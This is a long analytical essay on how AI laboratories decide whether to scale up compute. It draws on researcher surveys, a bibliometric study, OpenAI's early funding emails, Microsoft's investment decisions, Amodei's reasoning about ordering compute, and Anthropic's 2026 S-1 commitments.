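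By 2022 Branwen accepted that the big companies were scaling, but predicted that they would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their best models directly, and would instead use them out of sight, for example to reorder search results. A later note to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* calls this "the most important wrong prediction" in the essay. A 2025 note in the original essay answers "Roughly, yes" to the question of whether GPT-3 would start an arms race, though Branwen says it was ChatGPT that panicked the large companies.

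### ChatGPT and the merger at Google

OpenAI did not foresee the effect of ChatGPT either. *DeepMind CEO Called It Wartime When ChatGPT Hit 100 Million Users* (Phillips, 2026) reports that internal guesses of the number of users ranged from a few thousand to tens of thousands, and that the servers could handle 100,000. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and reached a million users in five days and 100 million within two months. OpenAI had hurried the release because of a rumour that Anthropic was about to launch something similar. The rumour was false, according to *Book review*, a post about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind.

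ChatGPT provided almost no evidence about what happens when a laboratory multiplies its compute. Branwen describes it as a somewhat improved version of a model that OpenAI already offered, with a more convenient web page. It did show that a huge number of people wanted to use a language model, which raises the payoff in the table above without changing the probability. It also made inaction riskier for Google, because a chatbot that answers questions might replace a search engine.

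Google reportedly treated the threat as a "code red". SiliconANGLE (2022), citing a New York Times report, said that chief executive Sundar Pichai rearranged dozens of meetings to deal with it. The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* recounts that Pichai also told DeepMind to build its own large language model, which became Gemini. On April 20, 2023, he merged DeepMind with Google Brain, which Alba and Love (2023) called the latest move to keep Google from falling behind.

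Demis Hassabis, who took charge of the combined laboratory, wrote to staff that day about working faster, simplifying decisions, and combining talent with computing power, but did not mention ChatGPT (Google DeepMind, 2023). In a later interview, reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, he acknowledged that ChatGPT had been a wake-up call and said that even Google "didn't have enough compute" for two frontier projects. A company may tolerate two groups with separate research programmes when their experiments need little compute, but if each needs the largest run the company can support, it has to choose one or combine them.

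Many Google researchers already believed in scaling when ChatGPT was released. Google Brain had announced PaLM seven months earlier, and DeepMind had trained Gopher and Chinchilla. (Why those results had not already led to a product is mostly a question about management, which a later section covers.) ChatGPT changed how Google acted on that belief. According to Phillips, Hassabis cut back open-ended research, shifted effort from science to engineering and stopped publishing important work that competitors could copy. One DeepMind researcher said there was "nothing like public humiliation for galvanizing action" and thought the company had probably needed a period in second place.

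Branwen writes that the change ended work on Gato, a single DeepMind network trained on games, robot control and conversation together. Gato was also a bet on scaling, but in a different direction. One product's success led Google to concentrate its compute on the kind of model that OpenAI had already shown people wanted.

Some people revised their beliefs about the technology itself. Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* quotes one speaker who would have expected a system trained on fourteen trillion words to be "pathetic", and who calls language models "unreasonably effective" because the result was so much better. This speaker raised their estimate of the chance of success because of what the models could do, regardless of who was buying them.

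### What demonstrations and announcements hide

The GPT-3 examples that people shared in 2020 were mostly the good ones. The venture capital firm a16z called them "cherrypicked" on its podcast page that July and asked how anyone could tell how good the model was. Suppose each user tries 20 prompts and posts only the best answer. If a model gives a striking answer 5% of the time, about 64% of users will have one to post. If a second model gives one 50% of the time, almost all of them will. A reader who sees only the posts would barely notice that the second model gives striking answers ten times as often.

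A model's failures also need careful interpretation. Branwen repeats a rule that sampling can prove that a model knows something but not that it doesn't, because a better prompt might have drawn the answer out. GPT-3's remark about the toaster shows that the model was unreliable, but not that every prompt would have failed, still less that a larger model would make the same mistake.

In 2022 Branwen observed that many outsiders judged the whole field by free services such as old machine translations and automatic video captions, although the best models in the laboratories were far better. A company that decided against scaling on that evidence would have based its decision on technology that was several years out of date.

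Anyone who counted publications underestimated DeepMind, but announcements can also lead people to overestimate how far an organisation has scaled up. When DeepMind revealed Gopher, Fortune (2021) pointed out that it was smaller than some existing models, including one from Google with 1.6 trillion parameters. By that measure Google had gone far beyond GPT-3. But Google's model used only a small share of its parameters on each piece of text, so the total was a poor guide to how much compute had gone into training. Anyone who relied on it would have overestimated how far Google had scaled up.

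Companies now publish less about how they train their models, which makes it harder to tell why a new model is better. Suppose a laboratory's rival releases a model that is clearly better than its last. The rival may have used ten times the compute, better text, or a new training method that needed no extra compute. Each explanation calls for a different response, but the laboratory can't tell from the release alone which one is right. If it guesses wrong, it may buy chips it didn't need or spend a year looking for a training method that doesn't exist.

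### Following the crowd

Large investments by others may look like evidence that scaling works, even when almost nobody has checked. In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, explained how people who reason sensibly can form an information cascade, in which they follow earlier choices and stop acting on their own evidence.

Suppose several laboratories decide in turn whether to commit to scaling, which is initially equally likely to be a good or a bad bet. Each has done a private pilot run that has a two-in-three chance of being correct. Each sees the earlier laboratories' decisions but not their pilot results, and follows its own pilot if the evidence is otherwise balanced.

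If the first two laboratories commit to scaling, the third can work out that both had good pilot results. Even if its own pilot went badly, good results outnumber bad ones two to one, so it commits as well. The fourth knows that the third would have committed whatever its pilot showed, so it learns nothing from the third's decision. It is therefore in the same position as the third and also commits. Every later laboratory does the same, so commitments after the first two provide no further evidence.

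The first two pilot results are both wrong with probability 1/9 and both right with probability 4/9. Otherwise they cancel out, and the next two laboratories are in the same position as the first two. A cascade is therefore four times as likely to be right as wrong, so the laboratories all end up making the wrong choice one time in five, however many there are. If 25 laboratories had shared their pilot results and followed the majority, they would have been wrong only about 4% of the time.

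Cascades can also lead every organisation to avoid scaling. In 2020 a sceptic could reason that Google must have had a good reason for not training a giant language model, since it had the money, the chips and the people who invented the transformer (the network design behind GPT-3). A second company might then hold back because Google had, and a third because both had. But Google's inaction was weaker evidence than the sceptic thought, since Google may never have tested the idea at that size.

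The cascade model fits AI only in part, because laboratories can use their rivals' finished models and run their own experiments as well as observe what their rivals spend. Bikhchandani and his colleagues also stressed that cascades are fragile. The people in one know that it rests on very little information, so modest new public evidence can reverse it. GPT-3 was evidence of that kind. The danger of a cascade is greater for the next step up in scale, when companies order data centres before anyone has seen a model of the size those centres are meant to train. A company can then observe only that others have placed orders.

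Even then, a company that fears losing its main business may rationally copy a rival whose judgement it doubts, as in the last row of the table. But the imitator's spending should not persuade a third company that scaling works.

### DeepSeek R1, GPT-5 and the releases of 2026

In January 2025 many investors read the release of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as evidence against the need for compute. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, and anyone could download it. DeepSeek had put the cost of the final training run for the underlying model, V3, at about $5.6 million. On January 27 the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then.

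DeepSeek had stated that its $5.6 million figure excluded earlier research and experiments, which at OpenAI cost far more than final training runs. V3 was also large, using 37 billion parameters for each token and training on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly ten times GPT-3's total. R1 was good evidence that a given level of ability had become cheaper to reach, but it did not show that extra compute had stopped helping.

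Whether cheaper training should make a laboratory spend more or less depends on what else changes. If the cost of the hypothetical run falls from 100 to 50, the sceptical laboratory's expected value rises from −20 to +30, and it should now go ahead. If easy copying also halves the payoff to 200, the expected value is −10, and it should still decline. Nadella publicly took the optimistic view, citing the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total use of it. He had an interest in saying so, because Microsoft sells computing power. The biggest buyers did not cut back. According to Phillips, Google's capital spending was $91 billion in 2025, and early in 2026 the company planned to spend $175–185 billion that year.

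GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025 who had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Some assumed from its name that it had been trained with more compute than earlier models, and took the disappointment as a sign that scaling had run out. But GPT-5's training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, so its performance could not show what happens when a laboratory uses more compute.

Three months later opinion swung back towards pretraining. Google's Gemini 3 outperformed its rivals, and Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, credited improvements in both pretraining and the later stages of training. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red", three years after Google had declared its own (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). A firm that had updated fully on each event would have gone from doubting pretraining in August to pursuing it in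 December, based on two products whose compute neither company had disclosed.

Google's lead was short-lived. By August 2026 its new models had stalled, according to Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026). An engineer told the magazine that Google usually responds to poor performance with a large reorganisation and "a reallocation of compute and priorities". Few companies have more compute than Google, so a shortage of it probably does not explain the trouble. By December, Google had recovered, and its Gemini 4 was among the strongest public models. Rankings that change this often depend heavily on how well each company is executing at the time, so they are a poor guide to whether scale itself is paying off.

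OpenAI's progress in 2026 is stronger evidence because the company also published its models' losses. Loss fell sharply that year, which is strong evidence that GPT-5 did not show pretraining had reached its limit. The fall is weaker evidence for buying more compute, because added compute probably explains only part of it. The same problem applies to Anthropic's releases, since according to McCandlish most of its 2026 models needed far less training compute than Grok 4. A rival could reasonably conclude from either company's products that much better models were possible, but could not easily work out how many chips to order.

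## What researchers believe about scaling and where they put their effort

In surveys from 2022 and 2025, most researchers doubted that larger versions of existing methods would be enough to reach the field's biggest goals. Over the same years, computer scientists moved towards AI, and language researchers focused on a few large models. These findings are compatible, partly because few of the people surveyed control a large compute budget. Someone can also doubt that scaling is enough and still think it is the best thing to fund next.

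### What language researchers thought in 2022

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds programs to handle human language. Respondents said whether they agreed with each of a set of statements and guessed what share of the field would agree. The survey ran in May and June 2022, two years after GPT-3 and about five months before ChatGPT.

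The survey's main statement on scaling made the strong claim that, with compute and data that could exist this century, "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques" would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. Only 17% agreed, and the gap between that figure and the average guess of how many would agree was the largest in the survey.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average guess |
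|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques can solve practically any important problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |
| The field should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |

The guesses may overstate how wrong researchers were about their colleagues. Respondents picked one of five ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and Michael and colleagues counted each pick as the middle of its range. People who had no idea and picked at random would average 50%, and all four averages in the table are fairly close to that. But another question, about where the next decade's most influential advances would come from, suggests a real misjudgement. Respondents expected "hardware and data scaling" to be the most popular answer, but the most popular, with 33%, was better ways of formulating problems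 and designing tasks.

Such mistakes can affect what people work on. Michael and colleagues give the example of a young researcher who avoids a topic they think important because they expect reviewers to reject papers on it. If many researchers do this, the field's publications will show more enthusiasm for scaling than its members feel.

The results cover 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of those who qualified. Of these, 73% worked in academia and 22% in industry. The United States accounted for 58% of respondents but only 35% of members of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main society, while China accounted for 3% of respondents and 9% of members. If more industry researchers had taken part, respondents would probably have been less critical overall of the focus on scale. Among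 academics, 82% thought private firms had too much influence, compared with 58% of respondents in industry, and people who held that view were also more likely to think the field focused too much on scale.

### The AAAI survey of 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed researchers for a report on the future of the field. Of those who answered the question on scaling, 76% thought that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

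475 people took part, 67% of them from academia and 19% from corporate research. They chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered those on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI, which covers robots and other systems that act in the physical world. If the questions on AGI drew a similar share, the 76% is based on the answers of somewhere between 150 and 260 people. People with strong opinions about AGI may also have been the most likely to answer them.

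Press coverage left out some of this detail. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* applied the 76% to all 475 respondents and replaced "current AI approaches" with large language models. Someone who expected AGI to come from scaling up a different current method would have answered a question about large language models differently from one about current approaches. Fortune (2025) presented the result as support for Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had said that human-level AI would not come from "just scaling up LLMs".

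Of the respondents who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit facts and rules. They answered before OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics in 2026, so their views may have changed.

### Why doubting scaling is compatible with funding it

The main statement in each survey resembles the strong scaling hypothesis. Someone who rejects it can still hold the weak hypothesis, which also calls for large computers. A laboratory's budget depends on whether the next $100 million would achieve more in a larger training run or elsewhere, and neither statement covers that comparison.

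Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI, but a 60% chance that the next large model will be useful enough to pay back 400 on a cost of 100. This researcher would tell AAAI that scaling is unlikely to produce AGI, but should still vote to fund the run, because its expected value is 400 × 0.6 − 100 = +140. Conversely, someone who is sure that scaling will eventually lead to AGI may still want to delay a large run until better methods make it cheaper.

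The word "unlikely" also covers a wide range of probabilities. In the invented example from earlier sections, the run was worth its cost at any chance above 25%, and many people would call a 30% chance unlikely.

According to a post by Teun van der Weij on the forum LessWrong, 77% of respondents to the AAAI survey prioritised designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. For them, whether a larger model is worth building may depend little on whether scaling leads to AGI.

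A third survey came closer to the comparison that a laboratory needs. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) ran its *Compute Survey 2022* in June and July of that year. More than 400 AI researchers chose the most important contributor to progress from data, compute, algorithms, the number of researchers and the level of support for projects. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin reports that 59% chose compute for the previous ten years and 40% for the next ten, as opinion shifted towards algorithms. CSET warned that self-interest may have influenced the answers, since researchers may like to think that future progress depends on their kind of work.

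In the summer of 2022, 40% of one group expected compute to matter most, while 17% of another expected scaling to be sufficient. Because the groups were different, the two numbers can't be subtracted, but they show how much the answers depend on the wording of the question. Michael and colleagues found a similar contrast within a single group, 57% of whom agreed that recent large-scale modelling was a significant step towards AGI.

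It is also hard to say afterwards who was right, because what counts as an "existing technique" changes. Laboratories have since added large amounts of reinforcement learning to language models. A sceptic from 2022 can fairly call that a new technique, and a supporter of scaling can reply that it produced gains once laboratories put much more compute into it.

None of these surveys sampled the few executives and research leaders who allocate compute at the leading laboratories. Their choices are better evidence of what they believe than any poll of the wider field.

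### What 7.2 million papers show

Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, studied what researchers did instead of asking for their opinions. They collected 7.2 million English-language computer science papers from 1990 to 2025 and picked out the ten most distinctive keywords in each abstract, favouring words frequent in that abstract but rare in others. For each year, they counted how many papers used each keyword and measured how unequal the counts were.

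Their measure was the Gini coefficient, which economists often use for incomes. It is 0 if every keyword has the same count and approaches 1 if a few keywords account for nearly everything. With *n* keywords whose counts, from smallest to largest, are x₁ to xₙ,

G = 2 × (1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + … + n·xₙ) / (n × total) − (n + 1) / n

Four keywords that appear in 10, 20, 30 and 40 papers give a Gini coefficient of 0.25. If the counts change to 10, 15, 25 and 50, the coefficient rises to about 0.33.

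The real figure had been flat for decades. It began to rise in 2017, the year Google researchers introduced the transformer, and went from 0.26 to 0.33 within eight years. AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% to over 55% between 2017 and 2025.

The rise is moderate, and it has more than one possible cause. When researchers in translation, speech and vision all adopt the transformer, their abstracts start to share words even if they still study different problems. A common method can be useful, because an improvement made for one problem then helps with the others. The Gini coefficient also rises when a growing literature adds rare words. Adding four keywords with one paper each to the first example raises it from 0.25 to 0.58, even though the counts for the common keywords stay the same. But computer science grew enormously before 2017 without a similar rise, so growth alone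 is unlikely to explain the break.

Lu and colleagues also tracked individual careers. They sorted papers into AI, systems and theory, and labelled 3.7 million authors each year by the group in which they had published most. They counted a move whenever an author's label changed from one active year to the next. Of 918,862 moves, 54% ended in AI.

The 54% of moves that ended in AI is weaker evidence of a rush into the field than it appears, because it covers the whole period since 1990 and AI is the largest of the three groups. A single paper can also change the label of someone who publishes once a year. Still, about 494,000 moves were into AI, and the other 424,000 include all the moves out of it, so AI had a net gain of at least 70,000. The gain was larger if many of those other moves were between systems and theory.

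The bigger problem for the debate about scaling is that the AI label is so broad. It includes fuzzy logic, logical reasoning, image denoising and even QR codes. A computer scientist who took up symbolic reasoning because they thought scaling would fail would still count as moving into AI. The career data show that people moved into AI, but not how many of them went to work on larger models.

### Whether breakthroughs use up their own ideas

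Lu and colleagues draw a more ambitious conclusion, that each breakthrough raises the number of ideas the field can sustain and then exhausts them faster than the last one did. They treat each noun as an idea. A noun counts as established once it appears in at least ten papers a year for two consecutive years, and as dead after three years without that status, though it can revive. The share of newly established nouns jumped after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom, and again after the transformer, but fell back both times. The number of active nouns also ended each cycle below the ceiling implied by a fitted growth curve, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the transformer.

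If they are right, concentrating on the winning method harms the whole field but benefits each laboratory that adopts it. A laboratory that continued unfashionable work would be paying for ideas its rivals could also use, so few would choose to do enough of it.

The evidence for exhaustion is thin, though, because researchers can use old nouns for new ideas. "Attention" and "transformer" were both ordinary words before 2017, so a count of new nouns would miss their new technical meanings. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs* (2024) examines the same problem with the term "language model", which researchers still use but with a different meaning. Lu and colleagues got similar results when they counted phrases instead of single nouns, but phrases can change their meaning too.

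The growth curves are also too flexible for the data. Each has six adjustable constants, but the AlexNet cycle, from 2012 to 2017, has only about six annual counts. Such a curve can follow almost any smooth path, so a good fit is only weak evidence that a ceiling exists. Lu and colleagues say that the years since 2022 are too few for a definitive claim about large language models. They report the same cycle in structural biology, which makes the pattern somewhat more credible. Even on their own measure, however, AI has kept producing more new ideas and losing fewer old ones than the rest of computer science.

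### How language researchers changed direction

Interviews help explain why researchers crowd into work that many of them don't rate highly. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 NLP researchers for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* between November 2022 and May 2023, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. About two thirds worked in academia, and most were at North American institutions. All had published at least three papers, so the interviews leave out most beginners, as well as people who had quit the field.

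Participants described a cycle that repeats every few years. After an important paper, researchers rush to apply its method to every task they can think of, which one participant called "land grab stuff". When the easy results run out, others study the method's flaws or look for something new, until the next breakthrough. Most participants gave low status to applying a new method to more tasks, but this work is quick, likely to succeed and often cited. One participant, asked which of their own papers were of this kind, joked that they were the most cited ones.

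They disagreed about where scaling belongs in this cycle. Some saw it as a reliable recipe that anyone with the hardware could follow. A minority thought it was real exploration, because recent models had shown unexpected abilities and training a large model takes difficult engineering. Gururaja and colleagues noticed that many participants said other people valued scale, but few valued it highly themselves as a research contribution. This matches what Michael and colleagues found with their guessing questions.

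Software pushed people in the same direction. One participant recalled spending about 90% of their time reimplementing other people's papers before shared libraries made popular models easy to download and adapt. With those libraries, new students could get started in a few weeks instead of six months. But anyone who wanted to try a different kind of model still had to build most of it themselves and compete on the same benchmarks. By 2021, 46.7% of papers in the ACL's archive cited BERT, Google's language model. No other paper had passed 27% in any year. Papers can cite BERT without using it, but these citations are a more direct sign of convergence on one method than keyword counts from all of computer science.

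Reviewers added to the pressure. One participant said researchers who try to break with the dominant approach get bad reviews, "and that's fatal these days", although most participants complained more about overworked and inexperienced reviewers than about bias. Publicity may also matter. In *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the chapter of the AAAI report that Rodney Brooks led, 74% of those who answered said hype drives the direction of AI research. Only 36% of the survey's respondents took part in that chapter, and they were asked how the mismatch between perception and reality was hindering research, which invites that kind of answer.

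Older participants remembered funders having a similar effect. DARPA had backed what one of them called "crazy" ideas that might lead to a breakthrough, but under a new director in 2001 it began demanding measured progress every year. Some participants blamed the emphasis on immediate results for the neglect of neural networks until about 2011. Others thought measurement had rescued the field from elegant methods that worked badly. Both views could be true, since neural networks scored poorly until researchers had enough data and compute to train them well.

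## How money and access to chips limit the choice

An organisation that wants to scale needs money for chips and a supplier that can deliver them. OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit funded by donations. By 2017 its founders thought they would need billions of dollars a year. In seeking that money, OpenAI changed its legal form and gave Microsoft the power to block its major decisions.

### OpenAI's change of mind about compute

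Much of this history is public because Elon Musk, a cofounder who left OpenAI in 2018 and later started xAI, sued the company. In December 2024 OpenAI published a timeline with emails it had selected to argue that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company. The court exhibits that GeekWire examined are also partial, selected to support Musk's claims. The emails are still better evidence than later recollections, because the people writing them didn't know how things would turn out. Both sets of documents show that OpenAI was short of money for compute, and the dispute is mostly about who wanted control and who was honest about it.

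In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, told Elon Musk that powerful ideas came from top people and that massive clusters "play a less important role". By June 2017 he attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. Engineers had by then learned to join hundreds of processors together for a single experiment. Before that, a large cluster could only run many small experiments at once, which Sutskever thought much less useful.

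OpenAI was training a program to play Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. Each experiment already used more than 1,000 processor cores, even with very small networks and a simplified one-against-one version of the game. Sutskever expected the full game to need experiments at least ten times larger, and he asked for ten times as many GPUs, the chips used for training, within one or two months.

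A month later he estimated the cost of the whole project. OpenAI had 600 GPUs and he wanted 5,000, at a cost of up to $12 million for equipment and $5–6 million to run it for a year. He estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000. Hardware spending would have to grow exponentially every year after that, but he saw reason to believe that AGI could be built with "less than $10B in hardware".

The July email is closer to the weak scaling hypothesis than to the strong one. Sutskever listed several key ideas that were still missing, such as how a system could use what it learned in one task to learn another. He expected researchers to find them once they had fast enough computers, much as physicists need a big enough particle accelerator. So OpenAI was planning around compute nearly three years before GPT-3, even though its research leader did not think scale alone would be enough.

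His numbers are now badly out of date. The $10 billion figure probably depended on his forecast that deep learning hardware would become ten times faster every year for four or five years. Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022, was only about eight times as fast as its V100 from 2017 at the arithmetic used in training. Anthropic now spends almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in one quarter.

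### Why Microsoft refused in 2017

Microsoft subsidised OpenAI's compute. In September 2016 Altman emailed Musk the terms of a deal to get $60 million of compute for $10 million (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now* reports that Microsoft expected to lose $15 million on the deal over three years, but OpenAI was on course to use up the compute in half that time.

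On August 11, 2017, OpenAI's program beat leading professionals at one-on-one Dota. Musk wrote to his colleagues that night that the win was "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step. Altman soon asked Nadella to support the five-on-five version, which Altman thought would take about $300 million of compute at list prices. He said OpenAI could pay for some of it, but not much.

Jason Zander, who ran Microsoft's cloud business, calculated that the deal would cost the company about $150 million more than the existing contract, and called that a "non-starter". In an email quoted by Windows Central, he told Nadella that the deal would make financial sense only if it brought in at least $500 million of extra revenue that Microsoft could not get more efficiently elsewhere. Altman then offered to share OpenAI's technology with the Xbox games division. The Xbox team liked the idea but would not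 pay for the $35–50 million of computing credits that came with it.

In January 2018 Kevin Scott wrote that he was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI" and that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Zander worried that OpenAI might move to Amazon and produce "some big new innovation" there, but not enough to change the decision. OpenAI took the Dota project to Google. In June 2019 Scott was pressing Microsoft to invest in OpenAI.

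A laboratory can be right about scaling and still have nothing to offer the company that owns the chips. Microsoft's refusal was reasonable given what it knew at the time. The Dota result showed OpenAI's researchers that more compute made their program better, but it gave Microsoft no reason to expect customers.

### From donations to investors

Donors were always unlikely to fill the gap. In a March 2024 post about the lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) said the non-profit had raised a total of less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others. Greg Brockman, another cofounder, wrote in November 2017 that OpenAI would need up to $150 million for 2018 alone. His private notes, disclosed in the lawsuit and quoted at length in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), also record Musk's warning that donors who saw the $10 billion goal would "run to the hills". Brockman noted that more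 money would not have made OpenAI move faster at that moment, but he was worried about the years ahead.

OpenAI's founders considered several ways to raise money. They discussed merging with Cerebras, a chip startup. They also negotiated with Musk over a for-profit company until September 2017, when the talks collapsed because he wanted majority ownership and initial control. Musk proposed merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla. For a few weeks both sides favoured selling a new digital currency to the public, but both then lost interest.

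In January 2018, Brockman told Musk that the people he had approached had an "appetite for donations" but a "very large appetite for investments". Musk left OpenAI's board the next month. In December 2018, Musk wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." He estimated that, without a dramatic change in execution and resources, OpenAI had a 0% chance of mattering next to DeepMind and Google.

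In March 2019 OpenAI announced a company under its non-profit that could take investors' money but limited how much they could earn from it. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July in return for a commercial licence to the technology and the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing. Gates had wanted Microsoft to build its own AI instead. Nadella later testified that he and Scott drove the decision to invest because they had concluded that OpenAI's work on transformers and large language models was more promising than other approaches. Amy Hood, the finance chief, expected Microsoft to make most of its return from OpenAI's spending on its cloud.

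OpenAI gave up some control to get compute. Microsoft had an effective veto over major decisions, because these needed the approval of investors holding a majority and it had supplied 85% of the investors' money. Microsoft's next investment, of up to $10 billion, also came with commercial conditions. Altman told staff that they had to reach $100 million of revenue to justify it, and Mira Murati, then a vice president, wrote in 2022 that this was the goal people cited most inside the company. Microsoft had also come to depend on OpenAI. Nadella called the decision to invest a "one-way door", according to GeekWire's report of the trial. In 2022 he had written that he did not want Microsoft to end up as IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft.

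OpenAI says it saw no way to raise the capital it needed without changing its structure, but as a defendant it has an interest in making the change look unavoidable. The emails do support the narrower claim that donations could not have paid for a plan of this size. That leaves open whether a smaller plan would have been worth pursuing.

### How the funding loop works

Sutskever's July 2017 email described how OpenAI would pay for its growth: "Increased funding needs will come lockstep with increased magnitude of results." Good results attract money, which buys the compute that produces the next results. Early in 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast why no laboratory can spend all its compute on training. A laboratory that did so would have no revenue, so it could not raise money or sign contracts for the following year's compute. But it also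 has to keep training new models, because otherwise it would fall behind and lose its revenue.

He gave a simplified example. A model costs $1 billion to train. The next year it earns $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it makes a profit of $2 billion over its life. But that same year the company spends $10 billion training the successor, so it loses $7 billion for the year even though the first model was profitable.

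Investors have to cover that loss, and will do so only if they expect the successor to be profitable too. If the successor earns $40 billion, the pattern repeats at ten times the size. If it earns $12 billion and costs $3 billion to run, the remaining $9 billion does not cover the cost of training it. The loop can therefore break down even when every model is better than the last. In the GPT-3 formula, ten times more compute lowers prediction error by about 10%, and customers have to value any resulting improvements in capability enough to spend several times as much.

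### Ordering compute before the revenue is known

A laboratory has to order data centre capacity a year or two in advance. Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Anthropic could in theory have ordered $1 trillion a year of compute to match. But if revenue then came to only $800 billion, he said, no hedge could prevent bankruptcy. With fivefold growth instead of tenfold, revenue would be $250 billion, a quarter of the cost of the compute.

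His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, thought this caution was at odds with Amodei's hunch that models amounting to "a country of geniuses in a data center" were only a year or two away, and asked why he wouldn't buy as much compute as possible. Amodei answered that he was fairly sure about the technology but much less sure how fast revenue would follow. For instance, new drugs still need trials and approval, however quickly an AI system designs them.

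Amodei's answer separates the question of whether scaling works from the question of when customers will pay. How much compute a laboratory should order depends on both, and on how much cash it has. Suppose two laboratories both estimate a 60% chance that revenue will cover a large order and a 40% chance that it will fall $60 billion short. The one with $100 billion in the bank would survive the shortfall, but the one with $20 billion has a 40% chance of going bankrupt, so it should probably order less, even though the two agree about the technology.

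Amodei also gave an example of what happens after a laboratory orders compute. The laboratory pays $100 billion a year for it and plans to use half to serve customers, which brings in $150 billion. The middle row below shows his example, and the other two rows apply the same ratio to lower and higher demand (all figures in billions of dollars a year).

| Demand | Compute serving customers | Compute left for research | Revenue | Profit |
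|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower than planned | 30 | 70 | 90 | −10 |
| As planned | 50 | 50 | 150 | 50 |
| Higher than planned | 70 | 30 | 210 | 110 |

The worse the laboratory's products sell in a given year, the more compute it has for research. The jump in research compute from 50 to 70 resulted from a bad sales forecast, though an outsider might take it for a bolder bet on scaling. The extra compute is unlikely to last, because a company that is losing money will find it harder to pay for the next order.

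Amodei, who has reasons to describe his own company as prudent, said Anthropic had thought carefully about the risk, while some rivals seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet". He did not name the rivals, and listeners had no way to compare the companies' calculations.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's orders became public with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it first sells shares to the public, dated October 26. Reports gave different totals for its future commitments, depending on what they counted. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, put compute and infrastructure at $542–567 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, included chip leases and put the total at as much as $750 billion. An amended filing of November 10 has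 the highest total, $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic has. Anthropic owes much of this money regardless of how much its models are used, while many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, its customers' outstanding contracts were worth about $10.8 billion, a little over 1% of the obligations in the November filing. Anthropic has been offering discounts to companies that commit to a minimum spend over several years, which would narrow the gap. In the filing, it tells investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments and that it expects revenue growth to slow.

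Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion of the total in the 12 months after September 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year (Williams, 2026, *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*). Without growth, revenue would fall slightly short of those payments, even before salaries. The payments then increase. EconoTimes gives $451.6 billion for the period up to the end of 2030. If that includes the first year, the remaining payments average about $117 billion a year.

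Anthropic is less fragile than these figures make it sound. Its revenue had been only $4.7 billion in the first quarter, and it made its first operating profit in the second. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and that its cash flow in the first half of the year was positive. The $131 billion would cover the first year's obligations almost twice. Anthropic is much more like the earlier example's laboratory with $100 billion in the bank than the one with $20 billion.

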